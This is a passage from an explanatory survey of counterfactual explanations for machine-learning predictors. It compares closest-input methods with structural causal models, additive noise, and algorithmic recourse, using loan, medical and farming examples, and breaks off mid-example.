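# Causal grounding of counterfactual explanations of machine-learning models

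## Counterfactual explanations, causal models and the gap between them

A counterfactual explanation tells a person how the data about them would have had to differ for a machine-learning model to give another output. For example, an applicant refused a loan because of a bank's model might learn that a yearly income of £45,000, instead of £30,000, would have brought an offer. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) used this example when they proposed the method in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They were addressing a legal problem. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation mentions an explanation of automated decisions only in a non-binding recital. Companies also have trade secrets to protect, and a modern neural network contains millions of interacting numbers that would mean little to the applicant. A counterfactual explanation avoids these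 obstacles because it treats the trained model, the *predictor*, as a closed box and gives one other input that would produce a different output. Wachter and colleagues hoped that people could use this to understand a decision, contest it, and work out what to change before applying again.

Causes matter for that last use because someone who changes one thing about their life usually changes others too. Most methods for finding counterfactual explanations don't account for this.

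### The closest input with another output

Let x be the actual input, f the predictor and y′ the output the person would have liked. The method looks for a new input x′ that solves

> minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′

where d measures the distance between two inputs. To get a form that standard optimisers can handle, Wachter and colleagues replaced the strict condition with a penalty for missing the target:

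> minimise over x′, maximise over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The method solves for x′ with a penalty weight λ, then raises λ and solves again until the prediction is close enough to y′. The optimisers used to train neural networks also work for this search, which adjusts the input while holding the network's weights fixed, instead of adjusting the weights while holding the data fixed.

The counterfactual depends heavily on the choice of distance function d. In one test, the predictor estimated law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score. With squared distance, the search returned values such as 0.3 and −1.0 for race, which the data set codes as 0 or 1. Restricting race to 0 or 1 gave one student with a grade-point average of 2.7 a counterfactual average of 8.4. To fix this, the researchers added up the absolute changes, each divided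 by the feature's median absolute deviation (the typical distance of its values from their median). This makes features with different scales comparable. It also tends to leave most features unchanged, so the explanation can be as short as "with an entrance score of 34.9, this student would have had an average predicted grade".

A smaller example makes the later arguments easier to follow. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, imagine an applicant with a salary of 75,000 dollars and savings of 25,000. The bank grants the loan when

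> salary + 5 × savings ≥ 225,000

The applicant scores 75,000 + 125,000 = 200,000, which is 25,000 short. Raising the salary to 100,000 or the savings to 30,000, with the other unchanged, would close the gap. If d is the sum of the absolute changes in dollars, the closest input has 5,000 more in savings and the same salary. If d is the squared distance, the closest input has about 962 more in salary and 4,808 more in savings, which is harder to explain to someone.

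Both answers assume that salary and savings can change separately. Wachter and colleagues built this assumption into their definition, which holds all other variables constant, and acknowledged that their explanations "make naive assumptions that variables are independent of one another". One reason was that people may use the explanations to check a file for mistakes, and a wrong entry for salary does not alter the entry for savings. Another was that an accurate causal model linking variables such as age, body mass index and number of pregnancies is very hard to build, and even harder to explain to a layperson. They allowed that counterfactuals from such a model might help experts, such as doctors choosing a treatment, but they wanted to find out how useful counterfactuals could be without one.

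*Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2020) tabulated 29 algorithms, only three of which took causal relations between features into account. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) still describes the basic closest-input problem as widely used, calls it non-causal, and notes that the causal model is often unknown in practice.

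### Equations, causes and noise

The usual way to write down what causes what is a *structural causal model*, in the form that the computer scientist Judea Pearl gave it. It has one equation per variable:

> Xᵢ := fᵢ(direct causes of Xᵢ, Uᵢ)

The sign := marks an assignment, which is read only from right to left. Changing something on the right changes Xᵢ, but forcing Xᵢ to a new value does not change its causes. Uᵢ is the *noise term*, which stands for every influence on Xᵢ that the model does not trace further. The word "noise" is slightly misleading, since for a given person the term is a definite fact about them. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect turns the equations into a graph, which must have no loops. Once all the noise terms have values, one can then compute every variable by working through the equations from causes to effects. Many treatments, including most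 of those below, also assume that no unobserved factor influences two variables at once, which makes the noise terms statistically independent.

For the loan applicant, Karimi and colleagues suppose that people save about 30 per cent of their salary:

> salary := U₁
> savings := 0.3 × salary + U₂

At a salary of 75,000, the first part of the savings equation gives 22,500. The applicant has 25,000, so the noise term U₂ is 2,500. This term covers whatever makes the applicant's savings higher than the salary alone would predict, perhaps a low rent or a gift. In the data that Karimi and colleagues simulated, the noise in savings follows a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 2,500, so the applicant's savings are somewhat above average for the salary but not unusual.

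### What would have happened to this applicant

With the equations in hand, "had the salary been 85,000" becomes a calculation. The part of the sentence that sets up the imagined case, here the higher salary, is the *antecedent*. The standard reading of it is the *interventional counterfactual*, in which someone or something sets the salary from outside and the rest of the world responds. Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024), in *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, lay out its three steps under their customary names:

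1. *Abduction*: infer the noise terms from what one has observed. For the applicant, U₂ = 2,500.
2. *Action*: replace the equation of the changed variable by the new value. The salary equation becomes salary := 85,000.
3. *Prediction*: recompute everything downstream with the old noise terms. Savings become 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = 28,000.

The bank's formula now gives 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000, so the bank approves the loan. A raise of 10,000 is enough, whereas the closest-input search found a required raise of 25,000 when only the salary changed. The smaller raise is enough because each extra dollar of salary adds 1 to the formula's result directly and 1.5 through savings (5 × 0.3), for a total of 2.5.

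The first step is easy to underrate. Without it, one could still ask what savings people with a salary of 85,000 have on average, but the answer would concern nobody in particular. The three ways of filling in the savings lead to different decisions:

| Savings at a salary of 85,000 | Amount | Salary + 5 × savings | Loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held at their actual value | 25,000 | 210,000 | refused |
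| Average for that salary | 25,500 | 212,500 | refused |
| Recomputed with the applicant's own noise term | 28,000 | 225,000 | granted |

If the antecedent concerns savings instead, the disagreement disappears. Replacing the savings equation with the value 30,000 leaves the salary at 75,000, because salary is a cause of savings, not an effect. The closest-input search returned the same input.

Restricting that search to realistic inputs, as many methods do, would not help here. A person with a salary of 85,000 and savings of 25,000 has a noise term of −500, which is ordinary, so the input is realistic even though it doesn't describe this applicant after a raise. Conditions of this kind can keep a search away from absurd inputs or fix a feature such as age. But *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* (de Aguas and Jullum, 2026) points out that, without an explicit causal model, they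 do not specify how a change in one feature affects the features that depend on it.

### Why so many methods assume additive noise

The abduction step was trivial for the applicant because the noise term is simply added on. In general, a model has *additive noise* if every equation has the form

> Xᵢ := fᵢ(direct causes) + Uᵢ

The function fᵢ may be as curved as one likes. The noise is whatever remains after subtraction, Uᵢ = Xᵢ − fᵢ(direct causes), which is the residual that any regression program produces. One can even skip the noise term and write the counterfactual value of a feature that nobody intervened on as

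> actual value + fᵢ(new causes) − fᵢ(old causes)

For the savings, this gives 25,000 + 25,500 − 22,500 = 28,000 again. Karimi and colleagues could therefore take four features from a German credit data set (gender, age, amount of credit and repayment period), fit the equations by linear regression, and put the formula into an existing search procedure. *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, a 2025 paper on discrimination, also calls generating counterfactuals "straightforward" when noise is additive.

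The causal counterfactual depends on a strong assumption about the world. Under additive noise, a raise of 10,000 adds 3,000 to everybody's savings, whether they are thrifty or not. If people instead save different shares of their salary, so that savings := U₂ × salary, the applicant's noise term is one third. At a salary of 85,000, the savings are then about 28,333 and the bank's formula gives roughly 226,667, so a slightly lower salary of 84,375 would have been enough. Both models fit the observed facts about this applicant, but they give different counterfactuals. The difference is small here but may be larger in other cases.

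The three steps also work when the noise is multiplied rather than added, because division then recovers it as subtraction did. The calculation needs an *invertible mechanism*, an equation that lets us compute the noise term exactly from the variable and its direct causes. Karimi and colleagues note in a footnote that their formulation also holds without additivity, as long as the equations are invertible. Some equations are not invertible. Suppose a model records only whether the applicant owns a home, and ownership depends on whether salary plus noise passes some threshold. From a "yes" we can infer that the noise was large enough, but not its exact value. Abduction then yields a probability distribution over noise values, and the counterfactual becomes a distribution too.

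Additive noise seems least plausible for images. If age is one of the causes of a face photograph, additive noise in the pixels would mean that every photograph is the average face for that age plus a pattern of differences that stays the same at every age. One could then age the person by adding the same pattern to an older average face, but wrinkles and hairlines do not change that way. A mechanism for images has to let the noise interact with the causes in complicated ways, which in practice means using a neural network, and subtraction no longer recovers the noise.

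Researchers still restrict causal models to additive noise. *CAFE* (2026) introduces a network that predicts counterfactuals for individuals without being given the causal graph. It assumes additive noise because, without some limit on the equations, data cannot determine a single answer for an individual. *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* (2025) presents a model that compresses an image into a short list of numbers, assumes additive noise among those numbers, finds the noise by subtraction, and decodes the altered list into a new image. Additive noise is much more plausible in these numbers than in pixels, but the method still depends on that assumption.

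### The prediction and the outcome

A causal model of the applicant can contain two quantities that are easily confused. The predictor's output, Ŷ, is whether the bank's formula gives a yes. Y is the real-world outcome that the predictor is meant to forecast, such as whether the applicant will repay the loan. Ŷ is by construction an effect of the inputs. Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023) stress in *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* that Y need not be, since it may be a cause of the inputs or share a cause with them.

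The gap is easiest to see in medicine. Suppose a model uses a patient's temperature to predict whether they have an infection. The infection causes the fever, so a pill that lowers the temperature can change the prediction from "infected" to "healthy" without affecting the infection. Similarly, the loan applicant can change Ŷ at once by borrowing 5,000 from a relative and paying it into the savings account, but the chance of repayment may well fall because the applicant now has a second debt.

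A closest-input explanation concerns only the prediction Ŷ, so it can be correct about the predictor and still mislead anyone who reads it as a statement about the outcome Y. Adding equations for the features, as in the salary example, does not by itself remove this risk, because one can model how salary affects savings and still ask only about the bank's decision.

### Two lines of work that did not meet

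Kladny and colleagues describe the literature as split between explanation tools that handle complex data such as images but contain no causal model, and causal methods that researchers had applied only to a few variables at a time, in simple settings with additive noise.

The first side grew out of the closest-input search, which works poorly on images because the nearest picture that a predictor classifies differently usually looks identical to the original, with tiny changes spread over many pixels. Wachter and colleagues knew this from work on fooling image classifiers, and said that counterfactuals would not be reliable explanations for images until someone could better characterise which images are possible. Later tools used generative models, networks trained to produce realistic data, to keep the search among believable pictures. As with the salary of 85,000 and savings of 25,000,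 a believable result is not necessarily causally right.

The examples in causal work stayed small. Bynum and colleagues explain their ideas with a hiring rule that has two inputs, group membership and qualifications. In *Counterfactual Explanations as Interventions in Latent Space* (2021), Crupi, Castelnovo and colleagues reused existing software by letting an ordinary closest-input search vary the residuals instead of the features, so every candidate passes through the causal model before it reaches the predictor. They tested this method on simulated data and on tables, including one from a bank.

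The split is real, though a little narrower than it sounds. By 2020, Pawlowski and colleagues had built *deep structural causal models*, in which each equation is a neural generative model and a variable can be a whole image. They used these models to compute interventional counterfactuals. Kladny and colleagues found that such models had not been linked to counterfactual explanations. Their method makes the link using neural networks that are at least approximately invertible. It computes *backtracking* counterfactuals, which keep every equation and change the noise terms instead.

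Researchers share the word "counterfactual" but disagree about what it covers. According to *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023), a review of the field, some researchers do not call the output of a closest-input search a counterfactual, and Karimi and colleagues prefer to call such explanations "contrastive". The term matters less than what the applicant can justifiably conclude from the explanation.

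This raises several questions. Should an explanation of a predictor respect the causal relations among its inputs, or does that confuse the predictor with the world? If the applicant acts on the explanation, when will the bank's answer change as promised? Which of the two kinds of counterfactual belongs in an explanation, and exactly what must hold for it to agree with a causal model? Can data ever show that the savings equation is right? Do the methods work on real tables, images and text, where the equations are unknown? Do the people who read these explanations draw the right conclusions from them, and trust them about as much as they deserve?

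## Conceptual arguments: should an explanation follow the predictor or the world?

People who want an explanation to respect "the causal structure of the model" can mean either of two structures. One is inside the bank's computer, where numbers go in and a decision comes out. The other is in the applicant's life, where a higher salary leads to higher savings. For the loan applicant, both fit into one set of equations:

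> real salary := U₁
> real savings := 0.3 × real salary + U₂
> salary input := real salary
> savings input := real savings
> Ŷ := "yes" if salary input + 5 × savings input ≥ 225,000, otherwise "no"

There are now two places to change the salary. If a clerk types 85,000 into the salary field, the savings field stays as it was and the bank refuses. If an employer raises the real salary to 85,000, the savings rise too and the bank agrees. Both results are correct interventional counterfactuals, and they don't contradict each other because they are about different interventions. The dispute is over which one an explanation should give.

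### The predictor as a causal system

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, drew this distinction to settle an argument about feature attribution, which divides a prediction among the features instead of altering them. SHAP, a popular attribution tool, reveals the features of an input one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each feature with the average change in the expected output. One can draw values for the features that are still hidden either from the people who share the revealed features or from everybody.

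The choice matters even for a trivial predictor. Suppose f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so the predictor ignores its second input. Suppose also that the two features are always equal in the data, and are 0 half the time and 1 half the time. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1 and the average output is 1/2, which leaves 1/2 to divide between the features. If the hidden values come from people who share the revealed ones, then revealing x₂ = 1 first implies that x₁ = 1, and the expected output rises from 1/2 to 1. Revealing x₂ second changes nothing, so the second feature's average credit over the two orders is 1/4, although the predictor never uses it. If the hidden values come from everybody, the second feature gets 0 and the first gets the whole 1/2.

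Janzing and colleagues defend the second choice on causal grounds. An algorithm's inputs cause its output, so someone who wants to know what the algorithm does doesn't need to know how the real features cause one another. Setting one input by hand cuts its link to the real feature and leaves the other inputs unchanged.

They did not discuss counterfactual explanations, but the argument extends easily to them. A closest-input search gives every input a value and runs the predictor, so there are no hidden features to fill in. The predictor usually has no noise term either, so there is nothing to infer in the abduction step. "Had the inputs been these, the output would have been that" is then a true causal statement about the predictor, with or without a savings equation, and anyone with access can check it by running the predictor once.

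Janzing and colleagues' numerical evidence is weaker than their argument. They compared the two choices on linear predictors and took the correct credit of a feature to be its coefficient times its distance from the mean. Drawing the hidden values from the whole population gives exactly this quantity, apart from sampling error, so the comparison is circular. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) replied with two applications on real data and concluded that neither choice is right in general, because whether an attribution should be faithful to the model or to the data depends on the application.

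An explanation that is faithful to the data can still be unfaithful to the world. Someone with savings of 30,000 probably earns more than someone with 25,000, and the data reflect this, but paying 5,000 into a savings account does not raise anybody's salary. Working out the effect of the payment requires the causal equations, not just the correlation.

*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) applies the predictor view to medical scans. It treats the classifier as the causal model and the pixels as independent causes of its output. A tumour in a patient changes many pixels of a scan together, but no input pixel affects another inside the classifier. The method starts with a scan classified as healthy and finds the most similar scan classified as diseased. It masks parts of the diseased scan to find which pixels are enough for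 that classification. It then gradually moves the pixels in a small patch of the healthy scan towards the values of those pixels until the classification changes.

The method uses no generative model, because a generative model would add its own learned assumptions about what scans look like, and an auditor could not tell which of the two networks was responsible for a change. The altered scan therefore need not resemble any real disease. If a patch that no doctor would recognise makes the classifier predict a tumour, the auditor has found a fault. On 560 brain-scan slices that the classifier had called tumour-free, the better version of the method changed the classification for 85 per cent while keeping the image close to the original. On 277 skin images, with a looser limit on one of the distance measures, it changed 67 per cent. These figures measure how often the classification changed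 within a given distance of the original image. They don't measure whether a doctor learns anything from the altered images, which Kelly and colleagues leave to future work.

This works well for an auditor, who can set the inputs at will. A loan applicant can set an input directly only by correcting a wrong entry or by lying. Any other change requires a change in the applicant's actual circumstances, and the savings equation then affects the result whether or not the explanation mentions it. The proofs about acting on an explanation address when such advice succeeds.

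### What a single altered input leaves out

White and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, accept that the predictor is the thing to explain but still find counterfactual explanations inadequate. They start from the philosopher James Woodward's view that an explanation must show what would have happened if things had been different. In his account, an explanation of why Y has the value y consists of a general equation linking X to Y and the statement that X has the value x. Both must be at least approximately true. The equation must give y when someone sets X to x, and it must correctly give a different value of Y for at least one other setting of X.

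A closest-input search finds input values that would change the prediction, but not the equation that relates the inputs to the prediction. In White and d'Avila Garcez's example, a bank refuses a loan to a Mr Jones, who is 45, has a degree and earns 32,000 dollars. The bank tells him that 35,000 would have been enough. This doesn't tell him whether each extra dollar brought him closer or whether the predictor ignored his salary until it reached exactly 35,000. It also doesn't tell him whether 34,000 would be enough if he enrolled on an MBA. White and d'Avila Garcez ask us to imagine physicists who list individual counterfactuals and never look for the governing equation.

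Their own method, CLEAR, looks for one. It generates many artificial inputs near the actual one, runs the predictor on them, and fits a regression equation to the results. It also searches for counterfactuals and checks the equation against them. In one example with census data, changing a person's status to "married" moved a neural network's output to 0.57, while the equation predicted 0.61. CLEAR reports the difference of 0.04 so the reader knows how far to trust the equation.

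White and d'Avila Garcez's "causal equation" describes only the predictor, although the phrase may suggest a model of the world. They say their concern is opposite to that of Karimi and colleagues, who asked how salary affects savings. Their method, CLEAR, even assumes that each input can change without the others.

Defenders of the bare counterfactual can reply that Wachter and colleagues never meant to describe the algorithm, and that their statement about one other input is exactly true, while a fitted equation is only approximately true. They can also reply that few applicants could read an equation with logistic functions and interaction terms. White and d'Avila Garcez answer this second point by giving different users different amounts of detail. They suggest that a bar chart of the most important features and some counterfactuals may be sufficient for a bank customer. Their argument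 shows that an altered input is an incomplete explanation, but this proposal concedes a good deal to the defenders because it still relies on altered inputs.

By Woodward's test for direct causes, X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a set of variables, if some change to X would change Y while all the other variables in the set keep their values. Both inputs of the bank's formula pass, since a salary of 100,000 or savings of 30,000 would alone turn the refusal into an approval. The closest-input search with absolute distances returns only the savings, so its explanation is incomplete because it includes one genuine cause and omits the other. If the distance function weighted each dollar of savings six times as heavily as a dollar of salary, the search would return the salary and omit the savings.

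The closest counterfactual would not include a change that makes no difference to the output, at least if every change adds to the distance. Undoing that change would give a closer input with the same result. *Position* (Karimi, 2026) repeats the complaint that counterfactual methods without causal grounding lead to spurious correlations and incomplete explanations. If a counterfactual is meant to describe what the predictor does, only the complaint about incompleteness is right. That complaint is serious for someone who wants to contest a decision. An applicant who suspects that the bank's model uses ethnicity cannot infer from a counterfactual about savings that the model does not use it, particularly since the bank chooses the distance function.

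A correct explanation can still mislead someone about nearby inputs. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a 32-year-old with an income of 50,000 dollars and 4,000 in her account. The bank tells her that she needs 14,000 in the account. She plans to raise her income to 55,000, save 5,000 a year, and apply again at 34. Her plan assumes that a higher income or balance cannot hurt, and that the answer would be the same for someone two years older. She may also assume that people much like her would get the same advice. The counterfactual guarantees none of these assumptions, and all of them can be false if the predictor has an irregular decision boundary.

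Their remedy is a card that states the range of inputs over which the counterfactual holds. Formally, a counterfactual x′ is stable if the predictor always gives the favourable answer within a box of inputs around it, defined by a lower and an upper limit for each feature. For a decision tree trained on German credit data, one such card advises an applicant to open a savings account and put 100 Deutschmarks in it. The advice also holds for any larger amount, as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account. Housing and other credits make no difference, but a change of job might. The card gives less information than the full equation but is much easier to read. It still describes only the predictor, so the applicant learns which changes would spoil the result but not which of them her own actions will cause.

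### What to hold fixed and what to leave alone

*Causal Explanations and XAI* (Beckers, 2022) starts from the person who acts and distinguishes three readings of "had X been different". In the first, all other variables keep their actual values, which is how Wachter and colleagues read it. In the second, the other variables respond to X according to the causal equations. In the third, the explainer chooses a set of variables W to hold at their actual values, while the rest respond.

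For the loan applicant, the first reading asks for a salary of 100,000 and the second for only 85,000. It would be natural to conclude that the second is better, but Beckers disagrees. An applicant who hears that a salary of 85,000 is enough may think that the savings no longer matter and spend some of them, after which the bank refuses again. The number was correct, but the applicant did not know what it depended on. He therefore wants the explanation to name two sets of variables: W, which must stay at their actual values, and N, which nobody may interfere with. In words close to his definition:

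> "X = x rather than x′" is a counterfactual explanation of Y = y, relative to W = w and N, if
> (1) x and w are the actual values, and setting X = x and W = w guarantees Y = y as long as nobody intervenes on N; and
> (2) setting X = x′ and W = w guarantees a different output as long as nobody intervenes on N.

"Guarantees" means the result holds whatever values the remaining variables take. The difference between W and N is easy to miss. Holding savings at 25,000 while the salary rises is an intervention, because the applicant would have to spend whatever the raise adds. Leaving savings alone means letting the applicant keep saving as usual.

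Beckers's version of the example has four features: salary, savings, an initial deposit, and whether the applicant rents a safety deposit box. People rent a box when their savings exceed a million. The initial deposit replaces the noise term in the savings equation, so it is 2,500 for this applicant.

In this version, the bank grants the loan only if salary + 5 × savings is more than 225,000. A salary of exactly 85,000 would just miss, so the explanation is "a salary of 75,000 rather than 85,001", with the deposit held at 2,500 and savings not set directly.

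Both conditions hold. At a salary of 75,000 the bank refuses, with or without a deposit box. At 85,001 the savings come to 28,000.30 and the sum to 225,002.50, so the bank agrees. Withdrawing one dollar from those savings would lower the sum to 224,997.50 and the bank would refuse, so the explanation has to mention the savings. The explanation that requires a higher salary, "75,000 rather than 100,001", puts the savings in W at 25,000 and needs neither the deposit nor the savings equation.

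Beckers also proves that the three readings always agree if no input causes another. This explains much of the dispute. Inputs do not affect one another inside a predictor, so someone who studies only the predictor has no reason to choose between the readings. The choice matters when the features describe a person's life, where one can affect another. Beckers helped develop the medical-imaging method above, which relies on inputs not causing one another. That assumption is consistent with the 2022 paper because the paper is about guiding action, while the imaging method is about auditing a classifier.

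In the safety deposit box example, everyone with a box has large savings and gets a loan, so a learning algorithm might conclude that having a box is enough to get a loan. Beckers calls it absurd to advise people to rent a box, because the loan really depends on salary and savings. Those who think explanations should follow the predictor can reply that this is right only if the bank uses the true formula. If it uses the learned rule, renting a box will work, and an explanation that leaves this out hides a serious flaw in the predictor. The causal model of the world has to include the predictor in use, and Beckers's requirement that the model and predictor agree on all observations does not ensure this. He also assumes perfect knowledge of a causal model without randomness. His definition sets out what an explanation should state, but not how a bank could find it out.

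### Does every explanation need a model of the world?

Karimi takes the strongest position on the causal side, arguing that explanation methods disagree because they neglect the causal model that would show which is right. He sorts questions into three groups, about the data, the predictor and individual decisions, and offers a proof that the true structural causal model is necessary and sufficient to answer them. The proof is less informative than it sounds, because he defines an accurate and complete answer as one that matches what the true causal model predicts. He also recognises that questions about how the predictor works concern the predictor's own causal model, so knowing how salary affects savings doesn't help answer them.

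In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) take the opposite approach, which starts without any causes. They treat a predictor as a table that assigns a class to every combination of feature values. They list nine properties that one might want from an explanation method, prove that some sets of them are incompatible, and show that the compatible sets lead to five types of counterfactual.

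Their example is a predictor that chooses where to take a friend. On hot days it chooses the beach. It chooses the mountain if the day is mild and the friend likes climbing, or if it is freezing and she likes skiing. Otherwise it chooses the cinema. Suppose it is freezing and she likes reading, so they go to the cinema. "Had she liked skiing, they would have gone elsewhere" is true, because freezing weather and skiing lead to the mountain. But on a mild day a friend who likes skiing goes to the cinema too. Amgoud and Cooper call liking skiing a *credulous* reason, since it works only if everything else stays as it is. Hot weather is a *sceptical* reason, because it leads to the beach whatever she likes.

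Nearly all existing methods, including the one by Wachter and colleagues, produce credulous reasons, the weakest of the five types. So by the programme's own standards, these methods have the weakness that White and d'Avila Garcez, and Günther and colleagues, complain about. Credulous reasons are popular because one always exists, while no method can always find a reason that consists only of new values and holds whatever values the other features take. For example, suppose a predictor outputs whether two yes-or-no features agree. If both are "no", changing the first to "yes" changes the output only if the second stays "no", and changing both restores the original output.

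None of the nine properties concerns how features influence one another. Preserving known causal relations appears only in a list of optional extras, alongside fairness and similarity. This affects even some of the stronger types. Suppose it is freezing, the friend likes skiing, and they go to the mountain. The framework allows "had it not been freezing, the decision would have been different", because if she still likes skiing, they go to the beach on a hot day and to the cinema on a mild one. But if her taste depends on the weather, and she prefers climbing on mild days, they would have gone to the mountain on a mild day too.

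"Had it been hot" avoids this problem because it holds for every activity, including whichever one the weather makes her prefer. An explanation of this kind needs no causal model of the features, and the loan example also has such an explanation. Savings of 45,001 contribute 225,005 to Beckers's formula, which is enough at any salary, even zero. The bank could promise this without knowing how people save. But the applicant would need 20,001 more in savings, whereas a little over 5,000 more would be enough if the salary stayed the same.

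Such a promise is also hard to verify. Running the predictor once confirms that one altered input changes the class, but confirming that a few values change it whatever the other features do requires ruling out every exception. Amgoud and Cooper prove that this is co-NP-complete for predictors written as logical formulas, so every known method can require a search that grows exponentially with the number of features. Where such a guarantee is impractical to compute, an explanation meant for someone who will act on it has to specify what happens to the other features, which requires a causal model of them.

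## Proofs about acting on an explanation

Suppose the loan applicant makes real-life changes to exactly the features listed in a closest-input explanation and applies again. Karimi and colleagues proved under what conditions the bank will then see the input described in the explanation, and they proposed another way to choose what to recommend.

### When the instruction leads to the promised input

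Let x be the actual input and x + δ the input in the explanation. Let I be the set of features that the explanation changes, which are those where δᵢ is not zero. The applicant intervenes on the features in I and does nothing about the others. With additive noise, feature i then takes the value

> xᵢ + δᵢ, if i is in I
> xᵢ + fᵢ(new causes) − fᵢ(old causes), if i is not in I

The proposition is that the applicant in general reaches x + δ, and can therefore count on the promised decision, if and only if no feature in I directly or indirectly affects a feature outside I.

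To see why, we can divide the features into three groups: those in I, those outside I that are effects of something in I, and the rest. The features in I take their promised values because the applicant sets them. The rest have the same causes as before, so the two fᵢ terms cancel and their values don't change. If there are no effects outside I, every feature therefore has its promised value, and the predictor gives the promised output. If there are such effects, at least one of them has a direct cause that changed, so its value generally changes too, although the explanation holds it fixed. The words "in general" allow for exceptions such as an equation with steps, where a small change in the cause makes no difference.

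As a corollary, acting on the explanation always works if no feature causes another. Karimi and colleagues consider this condition unrealistic because it would have to hold for every feature the predictor uses. If some features do affect others, a person could still get the same result by holding all the affected features at their old values, but this takes effort that the explanation doesn't include.

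An applicant can miss the input that the explanation promised and still get the loan. The explanation in the loan example gives two options, a salary of 100,000 or savings of 30,000. Savings have no eff

on other features, so an applicant who follows the advice about savings reaches exactly the promised input. Raising the salary to 100,000 also raises savings to 32,500, and the bank's formula then gives 262,500, far more than the required 225,000. The applicant gets the loan, but a salary of 85,000 would have been enough.

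Acting on an explanation can have a worse result in Karimi and colleagues' other example. A farming team wants a better rice harvest, and its main choice is where to put the paddy. An explanation recommends higher ground with everything else unchanged, but the temperature falls by about 1°C for every 100 metres of altitude. Suppose that the predicted yield rises by one unit per 100 metres of altitude and by one unit per degree of warming. The drop in temperature then cancels the gain from altitude, so the prediction stays the same however far uphill the team moves. A heated greenhouse would keep the temperature up, but the explanation doesn't include its cost.

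The change that an explanation recommends can also be too small. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) gives the example of a lender that requires income to exceed spending by at least 1 on a standardised scale. An applicant has an income of 1 and spends 0.5, so the closest-input search returns a raise of 0.5. But people spend a share α of any extra income, so the raise has to be 0.5 / (1 − α). If α is 0.8, the applicant needs a raise of 2.5, five times the recommended amount, and if α is 1 or more, no raise is enough.

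### The cheapest set of interventions

Karimi and colleagues therefore search over actions instead of inputs:

> minimise cost(A) over all feasible sets of interventions A
> subject to the predictor giving the favourable output at x_A

Here x_A is the interventional counterfactual of x under the interventions in A.

The loan applicant can get a raise of $10,000 or put an extra $5,000 into savings. If adding a dollar to salary takes as much effort as adding a dollar to savings, the extra savings take less effort. Karimi and colleagues instead divide each change by the range of that feature in the data, which makes the extra savings count as about twice as much effort as the raise. The causal model determines what each action achieves, but someone still has to decide how to measure the effort it takes.

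They also prove that the lowest-cost intervention never costs more than following a closest-input explanation that works, provided both are feasible. This is true almost by definition, since the search for the lowest-cost intervention includes the one the explanation recommends. The size of the saving has to be measured in experiments.

The answer also depends on whether an action replaces the equation of the feature it changes or adds to its result. Suppose the applicant gets a raise of 5,000 and a gift of 2,500 from a relative. The applicant presumably goes on saving 30 per cent of the salary, so the savings reach 29,000 and the total is 80,000 + 145,000 = 225,000. Karimi and colleagues call the gift an additive intervention, because it leaves the savings equation in place. If we instead model the gift as fixing the savings at 27,500, the total is 80,000 + 137,500 = 217,500 and the bank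 refuses.

The method's feasibility rules also use the causal graph. Nobody can set their own credit score, but it may change when its causes do, so the method forbids only direct interventions on it. If a feature must never change, its causes must not change either.

### How hard the search is

Leaving a feature alone is different from holding it fixed, so the search must cover which features to intervene on as well as what values to give them. Ten features have 1,023 non-empty subsets, and twenty have more than a million.

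*Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) compares this with the closest-input search. If each of n features can take k values, there are kⁿ inputs to try. An intervention can set each feature to one of the k values or leave it under the control of its own equation, so there are (k + 1)ⁿ interventions to try. For twenty yes-or-no features, that is about 3.5 billion interventions, compared with about a million inputs. The extra work disappears if the causal model is linear and all interventions are additive, because leaving a feature alone is then the same as adding zero to it.

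These numbers are for brute force, and a cleverer algorithm might do better. Artelt and colleagues reviewed the known results on computational hardness in January 2026 and found that all of them concerned the non-causal problem. For a single decision tree or a linear classifier, an algorithm can find the closest input in polynomial time. For neural networks with common ReLU units, the problem is NP-complete, so every known exact algorithm can take exponential time. The problem is also NP-complete for a linear classifier if the input must be one that a neural network classifies as plausible.

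Even an approximate answer is hard to compute in the worst case. For the version with a penalty for missing the target, Artelt and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a total of penalty and cost within a factor of 2^p(n) of the minimum, where n is the predictor's size and p is any polynomial. This holds for neural networks with one hidden layer, tree ensembles and nearest-neighbour predictors, all with yes-or-no features. For continuous features, the question is largely open. Practical methods often find useful explanations, but without a guarantee that nothing much better exists.

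The negative results extend to the general causal problem because it includes the non-causal problem as a special case. When no feature causes another and cost equals distance, the minimum-cost intervention produces the closest input. An algorithm that efficiently handled every causal model would therefore also solve the non-causal problem efficiently. This argument doesn't extend the encouraging results, such as the one that the problem is easy for decision trees when features are independent. Finding the minimum-cost intervention for a decision tree could still be hard when features affect one another.

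### Changing the prediction without changing the outcome

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2021) argued in *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* that the easiest intervention that changes the bank's decision Ŷ may not change the outcome Y. In their example, an insurer predicts a car's risk partly from whether it is a minivan, because defensive drivers tend to choose minivans. A reckless driver who buys one lowers the predicted risk without driving any more safely.

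They worked out the objection, and a remedy, in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022). A hospital wants to admit only visitors who are free of Covid, and it knows whether they are vaccinated and whether they have symptoms. The simulated world has three equations:

> vaccinated := yes for half of all people
> free of Covid := same as "vaccinated", but reversed for 9 per cent of people
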